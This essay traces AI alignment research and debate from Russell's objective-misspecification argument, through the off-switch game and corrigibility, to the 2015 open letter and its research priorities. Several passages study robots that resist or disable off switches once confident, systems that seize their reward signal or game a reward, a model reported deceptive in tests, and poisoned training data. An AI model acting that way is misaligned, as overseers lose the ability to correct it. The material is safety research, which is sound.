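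The reason is that the variables compete for resources. Take four goods, A, B, C and D, and ten units of some resource to divide among them. Each good is worth the square root of the amount it receives, so the first unit of a good matters more than the fifth. The true value is

√a + √b + √c + √d, where a + b + c + d = 10.

The designer's objective counts only A and B. The table starts from a division that gives those two goods too little.

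| Units for A, B, C, D | Measured value (A and B) | True value (all four) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 4, 4 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 3.16 | 6.32 |
| 5, 5, 0, 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

Between the first two rows, optimising the wrong objective makes people better off. After that, the measured value keeps rising while the true value falls by nearly a third. A designer who checked the system early would see both values rising and might conclude that the objective was good.

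The example also shows a weakness in the argument. With n goods of this kind, a system that optimises k of them achieves √(k/n) of the best possible true value. Leaving out two of four loses 29% of that value, but leaving out one of a hundred loses only 0.5%. The formula assumes that people can make up for the lack of one good with more of the others, and that having none of a good simply adds nothing. It is wrong for goods people cannot do without, such as breathable air, and a small omission leads to disaster only when it concerns such a good.

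In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when optimising an incomplete objective must end badly. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world and prefer more of each, but limited resources prevent all of them from increasing forever. The robot's objective covers only J of the L attributes, and the robot keeps improving its score for as long as it can.

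Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell began by proving that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could raise its score by taking a little more from that attribute. The last row of the table is an example. They noted that the final state need not be terrible.

Their main theorem gives two conditions for unlimited harm. If both hold for a level of true value u, however low, the robot will eventually push the true value down to u or below, whichever attributes the designer includes in its objective. First, the possible states worth at least u must form a bounded set (mathematicians call the full condition compactness), so that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than u. Second, at least one attribute missing from the objective must be able to fall far enough.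 The first condition holds, for example, if each attribute matters less and less, relative to the resources it requires, as people get more of it.

The harm in the ten-unit example is limited because no good can fall below zero. Suppose instead that there are two goods, x and y, that either can fall below zero, that x + y is at most 10, and that the true value is −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ. Five units of each give a true value of about −0.01. A robot that counts only x will reduce y as far as it can so that it can increase x. If y can fall to −5, the true value drops to about −148, and if y can fall to −10, it drops to about −22,000.

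This turns Russell's "often" into a checkable claim, but it assumes a lot. All attributes compete for the same resources, so the model leaves out cases where the robot needs an unmentioned good to do its job. For example, a factory that counts only output still has to keep its workers alive. The theorem also describes where the robot ends up, but not how quickly it gets there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell applied the model to a video or news feed whose designers measure advertising revenue and engagement quality but leave out diversity and community well-being. In their calculation, the true value rose at first, then levelled off and fell. It eventually fell below its starting point whichever two of the four attributes the designers measured.

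They also looked for solutions. If the robot leaves every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was, any gain on a suitable objective is a real gain, but then it must avoid disturbing things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, a person can keep revising the objective. Someone watching the ten units could let the robot optimise A and B, stop it when the shares were equal, and gain 0.32. This works if the person always picks the attributes that currently matter most, the robot wastes nothing, and it moves slowly enough for the person to react. The robot must also not hinder the person who wants to change its objective, but Russell expected a capable robot to hinder such changes.

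*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the theorem alongside other work on a cruder remedy, which is to limit how hard a system optimises.

### Learning the objective from people

Russell proposed that machines should learn their objective instead of having designers write it down in full. He started from inverse reinforcement learning, a method he had helped to develop around 2000. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a lot of a given reward, while the inverse method looks for a reward that would explain someone's observed behaviour. For example, a robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning can infer that coffee is desirable at that hour.

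Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, so behaviour alone does not determine the reward. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes every action equally good, so it is consistent with anything the owner does. Researchers therefore need a further rule for choosing among the possible rewards.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, describes two more problems. First, a robot that adopts its owner's reward as its own will want coffee for itself, when it should want the owner to have coffee. Second, people who are simply doing a task are poor teachers, since an expert making coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare filters are.

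To solve this, they defined value alignment as a game for two players, a human and a robot. A parameter θ describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, but both players receive the reward it defines. The robot does well only if it finds out what the human wants, so it has a reason to watch and ask, and the human has a reason to teach.

In their example, the human wants some mixture of paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human moves first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

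Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples, but it can't tell how strongly, so it makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she gets only 1.00 on her turn, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. A robot that assumes people always take the best immediate action will misunderstand a person who is trying to teach it.

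The group then simulated a robot learning to move around a grid, with 500 randomly chosen rewards in each condition. The robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations by an expert pursuing the reward. The demonstrator was also a program, and the group admitted that nobody could make a real person follow the strategy they had calculated. That strategy is also still difficult to calculate for large problems.

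Russell summed up the approach on his slides in three ideas. The robot's only objective is to realise human values as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what those values are, and human behaviour is the best source of information about them.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the same four researchers applied these ideas to the premise about self-preservation. In their model, a robot considering an action has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing human oversight. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

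Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.

Switching off yields 0. If the human knows which case is true and never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −20, so deferring yields 0.6 × 10 = 6. Deferring is the best choice, even though the robot does not value obedience for its own sake, because the human's decision reveals which case is true.

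Now let the human make the wrong choice with probability e, whichever case is true. Deferring then yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−20) = 6 − 14e.

This is positive when e is below 3/7, or about 43%. If the human errs more often than that, the robot does better to switch itself off. The robot's tolerance for human error shrinks quickly as it becomes more confident.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring if the human never errs | Error rate at which the robot stops deferring |
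|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | any error at all |

The last row describes the traditional kind of AI system, which assumes its objective is correct. Such a robot has nothing to learn from the human, so it lets her switch it off only if she never does so by mistake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also derived a formula for imperfect humans, for the case where the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Deferring beats the next best choice by

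σ² × r − |μ| × c,

where r is how strongly the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, on average, and c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is unsure (large σ²) and when her choices track her interests (large r). A human who presses the switch at random has an r of zero. The robot then has no more reason to leave its switch alone than it has to welcome a lightning strike.

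This answers the coffee robot problem by showing that a rational agent can accept an off switch. The agent defers only because it expects to gain by doing so.

### Where the remedy can fail

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised the obvious objection that humans make mistakes, using the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has good enough information about what it should do and the toddler has none, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. But a system that overestimates its own judgement will treat competent adults like the toddler.

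Their model optimistically assumes that people rarely make mistakes when a lot is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) called the assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's mistakes typically unrealistic. It extended the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and found that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. This result is much more general, but it doesn't make deference any more likely.

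Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot designed to be permanently unsure of itself often fails to do what its user wants, because it is more uncertain than the evidence warrants. This loss of performance grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from, so oversight is likely to reduce performance more as systems become more useful.

A more serious problem arises if the robot has the wrong model of the human. Suppose the true probability that the action is good is 0.6, but the robot estimates it at 0.99, and the human errs 5% of the time. Following the theory exactly, the robot calculates an expected value of 9.7 for acting and 9.4 for deferring, so it acts. But the true expected value is −2 for acting and 5.3 for deferring.

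Such overconfidence can easily arise from learning. If a robot infers human values from behaviour but the true values lie outside the range it considers, more evidence may only make it surer of whichever wrong candidate fits best. The designer, who could not write everything people care about into one objective, now has to make sure that the range of possible objectives includes one that captures it all. This is the same kind of task, though an easier one because the range can be very broad.

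Behaviour is also ambiguous evidence of what people want, and observing more of it may not help. Someone who keeps eating cake while claiming to be on a diet may want the cake, or may want to lose weight and lack willpower. Both explanations predict the same behaviour but call for opposite kinds of help. In his other essay for Edge, Russell acknowledged that people are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, but he thought that learning their values did not seem intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works. The diet example suggests that it is harder, because a robot's weather forecast can be checked the next day, but there may never be a similar check on its judgement of what its owner wants.

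*The Off-Switch Game* also makes the human's decision the robot's only source of information about her wishes, and calls this an important limitation. If the robot could learn the same thing in another way, it might disable the switch first, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites two discussions of problems in this area, Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) and an article on the "problem of fully updated deference", in which a robot has learned everything it can from people and so no longer gains by listening to them. The bottom rows of the table above show this case. It does no harm if the robot has learned correctly, but if it hasn't, people can no longer correct it when they need to.

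Russell's best reply to these objections is that the machine should begin with very broad assumptions about what people might value and should be averse to risk. Before doing anything serious, it would talk to people at length and study their literature and history. He added that people have left an enormous record of what they do and what they think about it, and that machines can share what they learn. Broad assumptions reduce the danger that people's true values lie outside the range the machine considers. Aversion to risk makes it more willing to wait, even when acting has the higher expected value. But both would make the machine less useful, and designers would still have to decide how broad the assumptions need to be.

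### Russell's position since 2019

Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* brought the argument to general readers. Its principles were the three ideas from his slides, with "preferences" in place of "values". Russell used the term "standard model" for the traditional approach, in which people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. In *TI pioneer*, an interview with the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, he admitted that he had missed the flaw in this model when he and Peter Norvig built their textbook around it in the 1990s. He said the textbook had contained a warning from the beginning, in its example of a robot vacuum cleaner. A vacuum cleaner rewarded for each bit of dirt it picks up does best by dumping the dirt and picking it up again.

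Russell has also turned against the word "alignment", which he did much to spread. In October 2026 The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reported that he thought OpenAI's decision to drop the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra was overdue. OpenAI had made the decision after tests showed that the model was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same interview, Russell said that he had first used the term in 2014 and now regretted it. He thinks the word leads people to believe that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable.

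This is less of a reversal than it sounds, because by 2016 he and his co-authors had already written that the best solution was not to put a specific purpose into the machine at all. But it does count against the 2014 slogan, because a "provably aligned" machine sounds very much like one that knows what people want.

Russell doesn't believe that today's leading systems follow his approach. In February 2026 he told an audience in New Delhi that training language models on vast amounts of text was "intrinsically unsafe" and that developers could not fix this by adding safety afterwards, as Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reported. He complained to ERR that developers train chatbots to please their users, so the chatbots tell people what they hope to hear even when it is false. This example is also awkward for his own theory, because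 developers who train a chatbot on people's reactions are learning an objective from human behaviour. If they measure approval, they leave out other variables, including truth. Russell's remedy is a system that is never completely certain of its objective and that serves everyone's interests, not only its user's.

His expectations about timing are more moderate than his warnings might suggest. In an interview from the same month, Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*, he said he had never accepted the argument that larger language models and more computing power would produce real intelligence. This fits the story about Szilard, since nobody can predict when a breakthrough will happen.

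Russell's demands of governments have changed a good deal since 2014. He wrote then that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, which he thought infeasible and misdirected. By September 2026, in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he was arguing that merely slowing down was the wrong idea and that developers should have to demonstrate certain safety properties before releasing a system, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. The two positions are technically consistent, because a condition on release would not regulate basic research, but he no longer relies on researchers alone to change the field's goals.

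Russell told ERR that AI agents need a cryptographic stop code that a dangerous model could not crack, disable or remove by copying itself. He does not rely on a machine's incentive to leave its off switch alone. The stop code would be useful when a machine was sure of its objective and wrong about it, which is when the reasoning of the off-switch game fails.

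## January 2015: the open letter and its research priorities

About two months after Russell's comment appeared on Edge, many leading AI researchers signed an open letter that made a milder version of it. The letter came out of a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, held from 2 to 5 January 2015 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit less than a year old whose president was the physicist Max Tegmark. About 70 researchers came, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). FLI invited no reporters and afterwards declined to release a complete list of attendees.

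In 2009 a panel of AI researchers had met to assess warnings from outside the field. AI researchers did much of the organising of the 2015 conference. The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee that included Russell, his co-author Norvig, the 2009 panel's chairs Horvitz and Selman, and the three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The money came from outside the field, provided by FLI, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk. Only one of the five sessions, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", was mainly about superintelligence. The others were a general overview and sessions on jobs, law and the prospects for human-level AI.

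A participant wrote on the Future of Humanity Institute's website (2015) that an open letter circulated at the conference. FLI released it on Sunday 11 January. FLI's page now dates the letter 28 October 2015, which cannot be right, because *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Cambridge centre CSER, reproduced the full text on 11 January and counted over 70 signatures.

It is less clear who wrote the letter. *AI Magazine*, AAAI's journal, printed it at the end of the year and listed Russell and nine others as authors, but those ten were the first ten people who signed. The authorship of the longer paper that accompanied the letter is better documented. Its authors are Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute, and they credit János Kramár and Richard Mallah, two of the conference's local organisers, with major input to the first version.

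### What the letter asked for

The letter runs to four paragraphs, most of them about AI's progress. Its criticism takes up half a sentence, in which Russell and colleagues observed that the field had so far focused on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose". The gradient calculation that trains a neural network, for example, works equally well for any loss the designer chooses. They then recommended more research to make increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial, by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

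The letter called for research on making AI benefit society as well as on making it more capable. Russell had asked the field to change its goal, but the letter only added one, so signatories did not have to stop anything they were already doing.

The phrase "what we want" also covers two different ideas. To an engineer, a car that fails to brake is not doing what we want, and the remedy is better engineering. For Russell, a machine that perfectly achieves a badly chosen objective also fails to do what we want. The letter doesn't explain who "we" are. An armed drone that hits its target does what its operators want, and a video service that keeps people up at night does what its owner wants. Both satisfy the sentence if "we" means whoever runs the system, though few people would call them beneficial.

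The letter does not mention superintelligence, regulation or a pause in research. It gives no date for human-level AI or probability of disaster, and its only reference to harm is the phrase "potential pitfalls". It describes AI research as "progressing steadily". The 2009 panel had described it in similar terms, but took steady progress as a reason for calm.

Because of these omissions, people who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign. Yann LeCun, head of Facebook's AI laboratory, signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two other pioneers of neural networks. So did Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values. The 2009 panel's chairs signed, as did Arel and Vinge, who had published replies to its report. Weld and Etzioni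 signed too, 21 years after their paper on softbots. Etzioni and LeCun thought it premature to worry about superintelligence and would probably not have signed a letter that called it a serious danger, while MIRI's researchers would not have signed one that dismissed the danger.

### What a signature shows

Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, was among the early signatories. Five days after the release, he wrote in *Artificial Intelligence should benefit society, not create threats* (Walsh, 2015) that AI which might threaten society's future was "likely still some way off". He added that researchers had been predicting for the last 30 or 40 years that it was 30 or 40 years away, and that he would give the same answer. He was more concerned about autonomous weapons and the effect of automation on work.

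Selman told Popular Science that one purpose of the letter was to calm the public. He said a takeover by superintelligent machines was "not that big of a worry for us" and deserved the attention of "a few people". But he wanted research to ensure that a system given a high-level goal would not reach it in some drastically unexpected way. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who had also signed the letter, said that week that one could construct scenarios in which human civilisation never recovers.

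Signing the letter therefore showed that someone thought the research was worth doing and was willing to say so publicly. That has some significance, because only six years earlier a subgroup of the AAAI panel had recommended telling the public that loss of control was unlikely. But we can infer almost nothing from a signature about how likely the signatory thought a disaster was, or how soon it might happen. The letter also did not commit any laboratory to spend money or change its plans.

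Who signed the letter is more informative than how many did. *AI Magazine* counted nearly 7,000 signatures on the letter by Russell and colleagues when it went to press, and FLI's page now shows 11,251. The magazine's editor noted that the signatories described themselves as computer scientists and statisticians, but also as artists, filmmakers, journalists and health-care professionals. In December 2015, Russell and Tegmark (2015) claimed in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* that "thousands of AI researchers" had endorsed this letter and a later one against autonomous weapons. They may have been right, but the size of the list can't establish it. There is also no count of the researchers who saw the letter and chose not to sign.

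Journalists read a good deal into the letter's bland text. Statt (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, told CNET readers that the letter "pledges to safely and carefully coordinate progress", although it contains no pledge and proposes no coordination. Popular Science accused such reporters of lying and claimed, without citing a survey, that only a tiny minority of researchers were extremely concerned about superintelligence. Musk's 10 million dollar donation to FLI soon prompted the magazine to add an update admitting that it had underplayed FLI's interest in the subject.

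### The research priorities

Superintelligence appears only in the accompanying paper, which Russell and colleagues divided into a short-term half and a long-term half. The short-term half concerns systems that people were already building or soon would be, and much of it has little to do with computer science. They ask which jobs machines will take over and in what order, whether a basic income would help, and whether anyone could define autonomous weapons precisely enough to ban them. They also ask who should be liable for driverless cars, since makers whose cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths on American roads each year might receive "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits".

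The long-term half applies only if there is a non-negligible chance that researchers will build systems that outperform people at most mental tasks. Both halves use the same four headings for technical work on robustness.

| Heading | The question | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | "Did I build the system right?" | Prove that a driverless car's software meets its specification | Prove that a system stays safe after it rewrites itself |
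| Validity | "Did I build the right system?" | Write a specification without unwanted side effects | Have a system learn values that nobody can write down in full |
| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | Remove the bugs that let intruders in | Contain a system that may itself misbehave |
| Control | "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" | Hand a car safely back to its driver | Design a system that does not resist being switched off |

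Verification was the most advanced of the four. Engineers had already proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its formal specification. But a proof about ordinary software concerns a known machine, whereas a robot works in surroundings its designer knows only in part. A proof about an AI system therefore has the form

if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.

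Such a system can still do harm if φ is false. Suppose engineers prove that a car travelling at 20 metres per second will stop within 40 metres, assuming the road's coefficient of friction μ is at least 0.7. The braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed and g is 9.8 metres per second squared, so the car needs at most about 29 metres. The proof is correct, but it doesn't apply to ice, where μ is 0.1 and the car needs 204 metres.

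The system can also do harm if ψ is the wrong requirement. The paper's example is the textbook's robot vacuum cleaner, whose makers ask it to clean up as much dirt as possible. On a floor with 10 grams of dirt, a robot that cleans once and stops scores 10, but it can score 60 by dumping the dirt back onto the floor and cleaning it up five more times. Russell and colleagues recommended basing the requirement on how clean the floor is instead. That is better, although a robot that maximises cleanliness might score higher by shutting children out of the room.

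They conceded that no proof can rule out a mistake of this kind, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against. This is hard to reconcile with their introduction, which defines robust AI as AI whose benefits are "guaranteed". Engineers can at best guarantee ψ, and only where φ holds, so they have to rely on judgement and testing for everything else.

Both difficulties get worse in the long-term cases. Suppose a system checks its plans with a set of logical rules and is about to replace itself with a successor that uses the same rules. To trust the successor's conclusions, it would have to prove that the rules prove only true statements. That would also prove the rules consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Russell and colleagues left open whether anyone could avoid the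 problem.

On validity, they considered writing an entire body of law into a utility function. Even encoding the laws literally was far beyond anyone's ability, and the result would work badly because legislators assume that people with ordinary values will apply the law flexibly. Training a system by reward has a different weakness, because a very capable system might take control of the reward signal. On control, they described work on "corrigible" systems, which do not try to prevent people from switching them off or changing their goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, published the following year, is an attempt to solve this problem.

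Much of this second half came from a small group outside mainstream AI. The paper cites at least six technical reports from MIRI as well as Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Someone like LeCun could still sign in good conscience, because the letter presents the paper's topics only as examples of useful research.

### The insurance argument

The short-term priorities hardly needed a special argument, because their problems had already arrived or were plainly on the way. For the long-term priorities, Russell and colleagues compared research to home insurance. A modest premium is worth paying even though the house probably won't burn down, and they argued that the probability likewise "need not be high, merely non-negligible" to justify a modest investment in research.

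To test this, let p be the chance of the harm, L its size, r the share of it that early research would prevent, and C the cost of the research. The research pays for itself on average if

p × r × L > C.

Most of the paper's argument concerns p, the chance that AI causes a disaster. To the story of Rutherford and "moonshine" it adds a second failed prediction, made in 1956, when Britain's Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, called interplanetary travel "utter bilge". This example has the same weakness as the first. Both also concern whether a technology will work, not whether it will do harm. If researchers have a 10% chance of building very capable AI, and such AI has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, then p is only 0.5%. The failed predictions support only the 10%, so any support for the 5% has to come from arguments like those in Russell's essay.

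The comparison with insurance also hides r. If a house burns down, the insurer pays the amount set in the contract, but nobody compensates the world if safety research fails. The research is more like a sprinkler system that nobody has been able to test, for a type of building that nobody has yet designed.

The larger the harm (L), the smaller the share of it (r) that research must prevent to pay for itself. Let C be 11 million dollars, roughly what FLI's programme cost, and p be 1%. If L is 100 trillion dollars, more than the world produced in 2015, the research pays for itself if it prevents one part in 90,000 of the harm. If L is a billion dollars, the research would not pay for itself even if it prevented all of the harm, because p × L is only 10 million dollars.

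So the argument works well for catastrophes, as long as r is not zero. But when L is that large, almost any project with a plausible story would pass the same test. Passing it doesn't make a project better than the alternatives, so a donor choosing between them needs an estimate of r.

Early research must also prevent harm that later research would not. The Future of Life Institute gave Owen Cotton-Barratt a grant to study this problem. In his summary, printed in the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, he assumed that superintelligent systems are probably many years away and will not have the same architecture as 2015 systems. He pointed out that more people can work on long-term problems later, whereas work on near-term problems has to happen now or not at all.

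Russell and Tegmark gave the best answer to this, arguing that the hardest questions may take decades. Suppose they take 30 years. If dangerous systems are 40 years away, researchers can wait until 2025 and still finish in time. If the systems are 20 years away, researchers will finish 10 years late if they start in 2015 and 20 years late if they start in 2025. Waiting starts to be risky at around the 30 or 40 years Walsh forecast, so even someone who agreed with him had reason to begin early. But this assumes that the early work will still apply to the systems people eventually build, and the paper offers little evidence that it will.

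### Musk's gift and the 2015 grants

Musk announced his gift on 15 January, four days after the letter. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, and he agreed with them (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). He treated the signatures as expert testimony, which is reasonable for the general claim that the research was worthwhile, but they were no evidence for his much darker view of the danger.

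By the end of March the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had received about 300 applications requesting about $100 million in total, according to its *AI grant results* (2015). Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals, and at the start of July FLI announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million over up to three years. FLI kept $4 million of Musk's money for whichever areas later looked most promising.

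The largest grant, 1.5 million of the 7 million dollars, went to a policy research centre at Oxford and Cambridge under Bostrom. The others were much smaller. Heather Roff's study of how to keep AI weapons under human control received 136,000 dollars, as *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reported. Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano each led a project on how systems could learn what people value. Fallenstein won a grant for MIRI's work on superintelligence, and Manuela Veloso, a member of the 2009 panel, won one to make systems explain their decisions.

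Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, contributed $1,186,000 of the total because it thought that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. In its published reasons for the grant, it wrote that the biggest risk was that the research "may simply turn out not to contribute usefully to the field of AI safety", which in the insurance argument means that r might be close to zero.

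Open Philanthropy also noticed that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners, and suspected that this was partly because of the small budgets. FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. The gap was unfortunate because deep learning had brought about the advance that made the conference timely, and it is the basis of today's leading systems.

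Dietterich received a $200,000 grant to study "unknown unknowns", features of the world that a system's designers did not anticipate. A standard classifier has to assign every object to one of the categories it learned in training, even if the object is of a new kind. Dietterich's team reported that one common method became more confident in these wrong answers as they gave it more training data (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, later updated by FLI).

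Their remedy gives each object an anomaly score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The difficulty is choosing a threshold that catches, say, 99% of new kinds of object when nobody has a labelled collection of them. The team used an unlabelled sample from the real world and an estimate of the share α of it that is new. The share of the whole sample that exceeds the threshold must then equal

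(1 − α) × (share of familiar objects above it) + α × (share of new objects above it).

Suppose new objects make up 10% of the sample (α = 10%), and that 5% of familiar objects and 14.4% of the whole sample exceed the threshold. Familiar objects account for 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 percentage points of that 14.4%. The remaining 9.9 points must be new objects, so the threshold catches 99% of them, while also wrongly flagging one familiar object in twenty.

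In 2018 the team presented a proof that the method reaches its target with high probability. The proof assumes that the sample resembles what the system will encounter in use and that the estimate of α is not too low. Under those assumptions, the result is real progress on the kind of ordinary failures described in the short-term half of the paper. It is much weaker evidence that research in 2015 could reduce the risk from superintelligence.

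### The charge of being "anti-AI"

Russell and colleagues ended their paper by "vigorously" contesting the description of the agenda as "anti-AI", without naming anyone who had used it. The best-documented version of the charge came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that gives an annual Luddite Award for the worst anti-technology ideas. On 21 December 2015 it nominated "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", and they won with 27% of a public vote among ten nominees.

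When it announced the result, ITIF (2016) argued that predictions of doom erode support for AI research by frightening politicians and the public. Its president, Robert Atkinson, named Musk and Stephen Hawking, who had both signed the letter. He conceded that neither was personally a Luddite, and that hardly anyone had invested as much in AI as Musk, including in making it safe. He objected to remarks such as Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon".

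Russell and Tegmark had already replied on Christmas Eve. They wrote that they wanted to ensure AI research could continue, not to slow it, and that an accident that shook public confidence might slow it far more. They pointed out that investment in AI had reached record levels during the two years in which the debate had intensified, and cited the billion dollars that backers had just promised to OpenAI, a new laboratory that Musk helped to fund. They added that the word "Luddite" had lost its meaning if it applied to Musk, Bill Gates, Alan Turing and Wiener.

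The reply about money is persuasive but not conclusive. ITIF did not identify any project that had lost funding because of the warnings, though investment might have risen even more without them. The two sides were also partly arguing about different things. Atkinson objected to frightening talk, which the letter had carefully avoided, while Russell and Tegmark defended a research agenda that he had barely criticised when announcing the award.

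Calling the letter "anti-AI" is plainly wrong, but ITIF's broader suspicion that such warnings would lead to demands for restrictions has held up better. Open Philanthropy had listed counterproductive regulation among the risks of its own grant, although it expected the research to make such regulation less likely. In 2025, FLI itself called for a ban on developing superintelligence, which many of the 2015 signatories would have refused to endorse when they signed.

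## 2015 to 2017: the AAAI presidents' case for robustness in systems already in use

Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and Horvitz, a former president who had co-chaired the 2009 panel, were the second and third people to sign the open letter. Neither expected people to lose control of superintelligent machines. They still wanted much of the same research as Russell, because companies were about to use ordinary AI software for tasks in which a mistake could kill someone.

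Dietterich had already explained his doubts to GiveWell, an American charity evaluator. According to *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (GiveWell, 2014), he did not rule out a chain reaction of machines improving themselves, but he saw no evidence that one was likely, partly because learning machines run out of memory. CALO, a learning assistant funded by the US military's research agency, filled its disks in about a week, and very few people were studying how a machine should forget. This is a weak obstacle, since disks are cheap. He also said that funding agencies cared less about safety than about basic capabilities, and that grants would probably interest more academics in safety. The roughly 300 applications for Musk's money the following spring suggest he was right about the grants.

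### The remark about science fiction

On 26 January 2015, two weeks after the letter came out, Dietterich and Horvitz published the essay *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research. They began by treating fear of superintelligence as the kind of anxiety that new technology naturally produces. They later wrote that AI doomsday scenarios "belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact".

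Some readers online took the remark as a dismissal of the whole subject. Others replied that these critics had cut the quotation off mid-paragraph and misrepresented the essay. The full text supports the second group on the essay's purpose. The sentence after the quoted remark says that a great deal of work remains, and the essay ends by insisting that nobody should put AI in control of dangerous systems without a high degree of assurance that they will behave safely.

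The critics' objection to the reasoning was stronger. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that machines taking orders too literally was "not a new problem", but they didn't explain why the usual remedies would still work on a machine far more capable than its makers. Those remedies included building a system that knows what most people consider reasonable and notices when it has misunderstood, and nobody in 2015 could build one.

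Horvitz was just as confident in a video released that month. The BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* quoted him as saying of losing control, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen". He expected people to be "very proactive" about how they used AI. His prediction was therefore more about people than machines, and it holds only if people take that initiative.

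By March, Dietterich was using the phrase "science fiction" more narrowly. In Stauth (2015), *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*, he applied it only to machines that become self-aware and try to exterminate humanity. He said the biggest risk was that the algorithms "may not always work".

### Five classes of risk

The revised version, *Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), appeared in October 2015 as a Viewpoint column in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of a large professional society for computing. The two men dropped the remark about science fiction and now wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating loss of control even if they judge the risk "very small and far in the future". Russell had set almost the same low threshold for investigation a year earlier. Unlike him, they thought it more important to work on near-term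 risks, which they sorted into five classes, up from three in the January essay.

Bugs are the most familiar class of risk. Engineers carefully test the software in autopilots and spacecraft, but Dietterich and Horvitz considered it an open challenge to guarantee the behaviour of a system that has learned from data, or of any system in a situation its designers did not foresee. They suggested adding a monitor that compares the system's behaviour with its designer's intentions and raises an alarm or intervenes if the two diverge.

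Cyberattacks are another risk. Besides breaking in, an attacker could tamper with a system's training data or with the trade-offs in its utility function. The system would then run normally but pursue the attacker's aims.

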